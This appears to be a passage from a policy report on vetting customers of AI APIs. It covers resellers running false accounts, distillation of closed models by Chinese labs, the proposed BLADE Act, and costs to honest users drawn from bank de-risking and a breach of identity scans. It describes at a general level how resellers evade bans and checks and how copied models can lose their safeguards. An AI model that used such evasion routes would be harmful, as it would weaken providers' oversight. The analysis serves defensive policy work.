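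Bans have a simpler problem, which is that resellers replace the accounts. Suppose a provider closes a fraction *b* of a network's working accounts each day, and the reseller needs *t* days to replace each one. In the long run, the share of accounts working at any time is

1 / (1 + *bt*)

If the provider closes 10% of the network's accounts each day and each replacement takes six hours, about 98% of the network is working. To halve the network by bans alone, the provider would have to close the average account six hours after it opened. But if identity checks made each replacement take ten days, closing 10% a day would be enough to halve it.

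| Accounts closed each day | Time to replace one | Share of the network working |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 hours | 98% |
| 10% | 2 days | 83% |
| 10% | 10 days | 50% |
| 30% | 10 days | 25% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that identity checks and bans are much more useful together than separately. An identity check that fraudsters can eventually pass is still useful if passing it takes them a long time. OpenAI's limit of one organisation per person should help for this reason.

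So far, bans seem to delay resellers only briefly. Just Security and Qian both describe resellers recovering within hours. Qian also finds that the suppliers of false accounts have adapted to each new check, including photo checks. Some of the harm falls on people in poorer countries, whose identities can later be used in financial fraud.

### Why an honest integrator can look like a reseller

The code-security firm is licensed, but its traffic resembles an unauthorised reseller's because in both cases the provider receives many strangers' requests from one company's servers. To find copying, Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts concentrated on a few valuable skills. The firm's assistant fits this description by design, because its software wraps every request in the same instructions and asks only about flaws in code. Coding is also one of the skills the Chinese laboratories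 were trying to copy.

An honest integrator can distinguish itself by showing its registration papers, explaining its product and sending a separate safety identifier for each user. The papers establish who the integrator is but contain nothing about its customers. Integrators create the identifiers themselves, so a dishonest one could make them up for users who don't exist.

A provider could test them by choosing a few identifiers at random and asking the integrator for the sign-up records behind them, with personal details removed if necessary. An integrator that had vetted its customers could supply the records quickly. The code-security firm would have trouble producing them for the reseller's buyers, which would at least show the provider where the gap was.

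### Sales that the companies allowed

Some Chinese groups use American models with the seller's knowledge. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times investigation in which both companies confirmed that they supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with suspected links to the Chinese military. The list restricts only what the Pentagon buys, and the sales were legal.

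The sales also complied with the sellers' own rules. According to the Atlantic Council, Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude any subsidiary majority-owned by a Chinese parent.

OpenAI and Google knew which companies they were selling to, so no identity check failed, and stricter document checks would have made no difference. These sales therefore aren't evidence that customers can evade checks. If the sales were dangerous, the problem lies in OpenAI's and Google's policies or in the law.

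Because OpenAI knew which API users were affiliated with Alibaba, it could suspend them in June 2026 when it suspected distillation. Anthropic, which excludes such companies, says it had to find Alibaba's activity among 25,000 false accounts. A ban may lead a determined company to hide its use, which makes it harder to monitor, while selling to it openly gives it good access until somebody notices a problem. The two cases don't show which policy allows more copying.

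### How much protection open-weight models leave

If a downloadable model will soon have the same capability, customer checks can only delay access to it, and the delay has been fairly short. Just Security reported in June 2026 that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That average spans several years and isn't specific to cybersecurity, so today's gap may be shorter, and the gap in cybersecurity may differ.

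If the code-security firm's assistant runs on a model from early 2026, an intruder can probably get similar help from a downloaded model. Vetting customers would then prevent little, although the firm's records might help catch intruders who used the assistant for convenience. If the assistant runs on the newest model, vetting might keep that model's extra ability from intruders for several months. Many hospitals could repair their software in that time if they had access to the same model and someone to do the work.

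The checks matter most for models that are well ahead of any public model. OpenAI requires separate approval for its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, above the "High" rating it gives GPT-5.6 Cyber. The average time others take to catch up doesn't show how long they will take to match a particular restricted model.

The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so most people would use them through a company that hosts them. That company could check its customers, but a skilled intruder could rent ordinary servers and run the model himself.

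Copying may itself shorten the delay. Moonshot, one of the laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude, makes the open-weight Kimi models. If the alleged copying improved them, weak account checks helped produce a model that nobody can withdraw. Just Security cautions that outsiders can't easily measure how much any campaign improved a model. It also warns that a copied model may keep the original's abilities without its safeguards.

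The checks are therefore useful, but each only for a limited time. A law that required thorough vetting for particular capabilities would need a way to relax the requirement once open-weight models had the same capabilities. Otherwise integrators would keep paying to restrict access to capabilities that anyone could get by downloading a model.

### The BLADE Act

Two Republican and two Democratic US senators have proposed to punish the copiers and resellers directly. Their *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify which foreign companies had copied closed American models and which had supplied the false accounts. Commerce would publish a list of the copiers and add both groups to its main list of restricted companies, along with subsidiaries in which they own 50% or more. The president would have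 to freeze their American property unless he certified that a waiver was in the national interest. AI companies could report attacks to Commerce voluntarily and in confidence.

The bill defines copying partly by the provider's own terms. A company commits a "model extraction attack" if it breaks a term that forbids using a model's answers to train another model, even if it used its real name. The definition could therefore cover a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary that bought access openly and then copied the model. It also gives private companies a good deal of influence over which conduct may lead to government sanctions.

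The bill defines a false-account supplier more narrowly, as a foreigner who "knowingly and intentionally" helps a company of concern get around location restrictions. Export law is broader because it counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A careless integrator would not meet the bill's definition, and neither would any American reseller. The penalties apply only to "persons of concern", so they also seem to miss a reseller in a country such as Singapore that has no Chinese owner or controller and does no copying itself.

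The bill does not require providers or integrators to check customers. Its supporters could reply that companies have checked customers for more than a year and that the people who evade the checks have faced almost no consequences. Just Security makes this argument for sanctions in general and proposes extending them to the operators who run the false accounts. It also acknowledges the risks, including that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. It cites research showing that listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

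The Atlantic Council proposes a measure that would affect integrators more. It would require AI resellers and business customers all the way down the chain to disclose their beneficial owners. The code-security firm would have to learn who owned its 400 subscribers, and the firm's reseller would have to do the same for its own business buyers. This would help a provider exclude a Chinese group's subsidiary that traded under its real name, but it would help much less against an intruder who signed up under someone else's name.

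## What vetting costs honest customers and small firms

Very few customers of an AI product want to do serious harm, so even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 intend serious harm, and its check flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. It will flag 80 customers who intend harm and 19,998 who don't, so only about one in 250 flagged customers will intend harm.

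The result is very different if the same check covers only a high-risk function with 10,000 users, of whom 50 are offenders.

| | All customers | Users of the high-risk function |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders among them | 100 | 50 |
| Offenders flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Honest customers flagged | 19,998 | 199 |
| Flags that are right | About 1 in 250 | About 1 in 6 |

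The narrow check catches half as many offenders as the wide one but wrongly flags only about a hundredth as many honest customers. One in six of its flags is right. To match that, the wide check would have to wrongly flag only one honest customer in 2,500, instead of one in 50. Narrowing a check is probably easier than cutting its rate of wrong flags 50-fold. The narrow check misses offenders who use only the ordinary functions, but that is acceptable if those functions can't help them much.

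A flag need not lead to a refusal, but someone has to investigate it. At half an hour per flag, that would take about 10,000 hours for the wide check and about 120 for the narrow one. Refusing everyone it flags may be cheaper for a firm. If each flagged customer would bring in $500 of profit and has a 1 in 250 chance of being an offender, the firm gains by refusing them all when it expects an offender to cost it more than $125,000. For each offender refused, about 249 honest customers also lose the service, and the firm pays no penalty for refusing them.

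### When banks dropped whole groups of customers

Banks faced a similar choice as American penalties grew. In June 2014 the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for litigation. Many banks responded to the tougher penalties by "de-risking", which means dropping broad classes of customers instead of judging each one.

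Correspondent banks, which make international payments for other banks, cut back almost everywhere. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) found that the number of these banks fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. By 2022 the number of correspondent relationships was down by about a quarter, according to the trade publication Trade Treasury Payments, though the decline has since slowed.

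Some of the loss of correspondent banks was an intended effect of the rules. Countries with a long record of weak controls on dirty money lost far more correspondent banks than average, and very few countries lost access altogether. Banks also had other reasons to leave. In a survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships, about 22% gave compliance and reputation, and roughly a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, partly because of the checks they had to make.

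The best evidence of harm to honest firms comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) compared exporters in towns where a local bank had lost a correspondent bank with similar exporters in towns where none had. Two years later, the affected firms' exports were 53% lower on average, counting firms that had stopped exporting. After four years, they employed 11.8% fewer people. They sold more at home, but not enough to make up the loss. In a later version, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues also found that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed.

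This is good evidence that losing a correspondent hurts exporters, but weaker evidence about why the correspondents left. Borchert and colleagues rely on the timing and on what 91 local banks told them about the reasons. Asked for the main ones, 37% of the banks said the business didn't justify the cost of additional checks, 32% pointed to stricter enforcement, and only 3% to weaker demand. BNP Paribas's offence was a breach of sanctions, so a duty to check customers might do less damage if the penalties were smaller.

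In the United States, banks most often dropped small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that made few payments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023). Thomson Reuters noted that this can leave migrants' families without money they depend on.

The U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) calls profitability the primary factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. The law firm Davis Polk objected that the Treasury was playing down the government's own role. The two explanations overlap, because required checks lower profits. If a bank earns $5,000 a year from a money-transfer firm but must spend $6,000 monitoring it, the bank will drop the firm because the rules have made it unprofitable.

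### Banks near the Mexican border

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed banks about the years 2014 to 2016. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) estimates that 80% of banks operating near the Mexican border closed accounts in that period because of money laundering risk. In most of those closures, vetting seems to have worked as intended. Nearly all of these banks cited suspicious-activity reports they had filed on the customers, and 80% cited customers who hadn't answered their questions adequately.

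More worryingly, an estimated 80% of border banks also limited or refused accounts for some kinds of business because those customers attracted more attention from regulators. One bank stopped serving money-transfer firms and similar businesses to look good to its regulator. Another stopped serving wholesalers that exported used clothes to Mexico, because many buyers paid in cash and the bank couldn't tell where the cash came from.

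Automatic rules can make this worse. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account after a set number of suspicious-activity reports, in some cases just one. Some banks also admitted reporting activity they did not find suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. If a bank does both, an honest customer can lose an account over activity the bank never found suspicious. An integrator that automatically suspended subscribers after a few flags would risk the same mistake.

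Banks also closed branches. Calexico, California, lost five of its six between 2013 and 2016. GAO estimated that a county with 200 suspicious-activity reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the following year than a county with none. But a high number of reports may reflect expensive compliance work, more crime, or both, and GAO said its models could not isolate the effect of the rules. The most urban counties were 22 percentage points more likely to lose a branch than the most rural ones, perhaps because their residents used mobile banking. Six of the ten border banks that discussed their closures said compliance had not influenced the decision.

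### What checks would cost a small integrator

The border banks are a closer guide to the effects of vetting than official estimates of the cost of the EU's AI Act, because the Act doesn't require integrators to check their customers. An estimated 69% of the banks limited or refused some kinds of business because they couldn't manage the risk, for example for lack of staff. Their software produced many false alarms, which employees generally investigated by hand. One bank reviewed its high-risk customers every three months.

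Much of this cost stays the same however few customers a firm has. The $29,200 a year estimated earlier for the code-security firm's graded checks covered only the checks themselves. If the firm also had to pay one person $120,000 a year to run them, it would spend another $300 per subscriber, since it has 400. A competitor with 40,000 subscribers would spend $3 per subscriber if it also hired one person. It would probably need more than one, but it would still have a large advantage.

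Existing AI checks also favour larger firms in minor ways. OpenAI allows each person only one verification, a tighter limit than the one every 90 days that Singh reported in Business Standard in 2025. This is a nuisance for someone who runs two small companies, while a large group can use a different employee for each subsidiary. Anthropic requires small, unaccredited penetration-testing firms to have been registered for a year, which excludes new firms however good they are.

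A small firm may also have to give up some of its customers' privacy. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive cybersecurity models for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep. If the code-security firm had promised its subscribers that nobody would store their code, it might have to choose between keeping that promise and using the more permissive model.

### Stored identity documents

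Identity checks can leave behind copies of documents that are valuable to thieves. On 1 September 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The scans came from IDScan.net, which checks documents for about 4,000 businesses. Intruders had been in part of its systems since April. The company posted a notice about the breach but told search engines not to list it, which made it hard for victims to find (Smalley 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*).

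The stolen data included infrared and ultraviolet scans of at least some licences. Machines use these images to detect forgeries, so experts warned that criminals could use them to make fakes that pass automated checks. A company that fails to protect the data from its checks can therefore weaken other companies' checks too.

IDScan kept every record by default for new customers, according to *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026). Only customers on plans more expensive than the basic one could have scans erased. A small integrator on a tight budget might well buy the cheapest plan from such a supplier and so leave its own customers with the least protection. An industry group also looked at 26 companies that sell document checks and found that ten published nothing about how long they kept the images.

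Six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other identity-checking companies in November. One of the four was Persona, which holds the documents and selfies that Anthropic collects. The breach was at IDScan, not Persona. Anthropic says it limits what Persona may do with the data and doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Leaving the images with Persona reduces the number of copies but puts many people's documents in one place.

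### Customers without the right papers

An honest customer can fail an identity check because of the document, the software or the country. OpenAI and Anthropic accept only physical, government-issued identity documents, and neither accepts digital or temporary paper driving licences. OpenAI also requires the document to come from a country or territory on its list. The company says that nobody can manually override a result and that it can't give further details about a decision.

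On OpenAI's forum, a developer working alone described completing the identity verification process and then getting the message "Identity rejected", with no way to retry. Another post, Chenchaohsun's *Requesting Staff Assistance*, blamed software for misreading the language of the document. These complaints don't show how common such problems are.

Location rules exclude people who may have valid documents. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend those who use its API from an unlisted country or offer access there. An integrator therefore has a strong reason to turn away everyone in such a country, including a hospital that wants to repair its software. A company can also exclude everyone because it has too little information, as Anthropic did in the June 2026 shutdown.

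### Reducing these costs

Grading checks by risk has the best support. The opening calculation shows how many honest people it spares, and OpenAI's vetted cybersecurity access shows that a check can also benefit them. OpenAI says its filters refuse fewer requests from approved defenders, so a researcher whose legitimate work keeps triggering those filters has a reason to volunteer for a check. Everyone else can use the ordinary model without one. In the banking experiments, banks left to judge risk for themselves barely distinguished between customers, which suggests that the law should specify which functions need thorough checks.

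Shared or reusable checks would let a customer prove something once and use the result with several sellers. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, argues that the IDScan theft strengthens the case for digital credentials that protect privacy. With one, a subscriber could prove that it was a registered company, for instance, without giving each seller a copy of its director's passport. The theft is good evidence against storing copies, but it doesn't show that reusable credentials would work for integrators. Every seller would accept a wrongly issued credential, and a customer wrongly refused one might be unable to buy from any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also currently refuse digital identity documents, which is another obstacle.

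A simpler measure is to delete the scan once the check is finished. Some suppliers already offer this. The integrator could keep the customer's name, the date and the result, which would often be enough for investigators. However, they could not re-examine a document that later proved to be forged.

Lawmakers could also protect a firm from penalties if it followed a set procedure and still missed an offender. In the example of the $500 customer, the firm would no longer have a reason to refuse 249 honest people to avoid one offender. The evidence for this is indirect. GAO cites a Treasury official as saying that banks attributed account closures partly to uncertainty about what regulators expected and how severely they would punish a mistake. Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023) reports that the Treasury's proposals included more consistent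 supervision and longer notice before a bank closes an account. Firms might follow the procedure only on paper, so the protection should depend on passing inspections.

Appeals already correct some mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the company's figures for the previous half-year show how many bans it reversed.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
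| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both. The figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't show how accurate its identity checks are. They also don't show how many people it wrongly banned, because fewer than 4% of bans led to an appeal. The number is probably far below the roughly 1.2 million it would be if the other bans in early 2026 were wrong as often as the appealed ones, since someone running thousands of false accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But 42,000 reversals in six months are enough to justify a right of appeal.

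A small integrator could afford to have an employee help customers who were wrongly flagged if it checked only the customers who needed it. In the graded scheme, 60 of the code-security firm's 400 subscribers would get the more thorough checks. If those checks wrongly flagged 2% of honest customers, the firm would have about one case to resolve. An employee could call that customer, explain which document was missing and accept another kind of proof.
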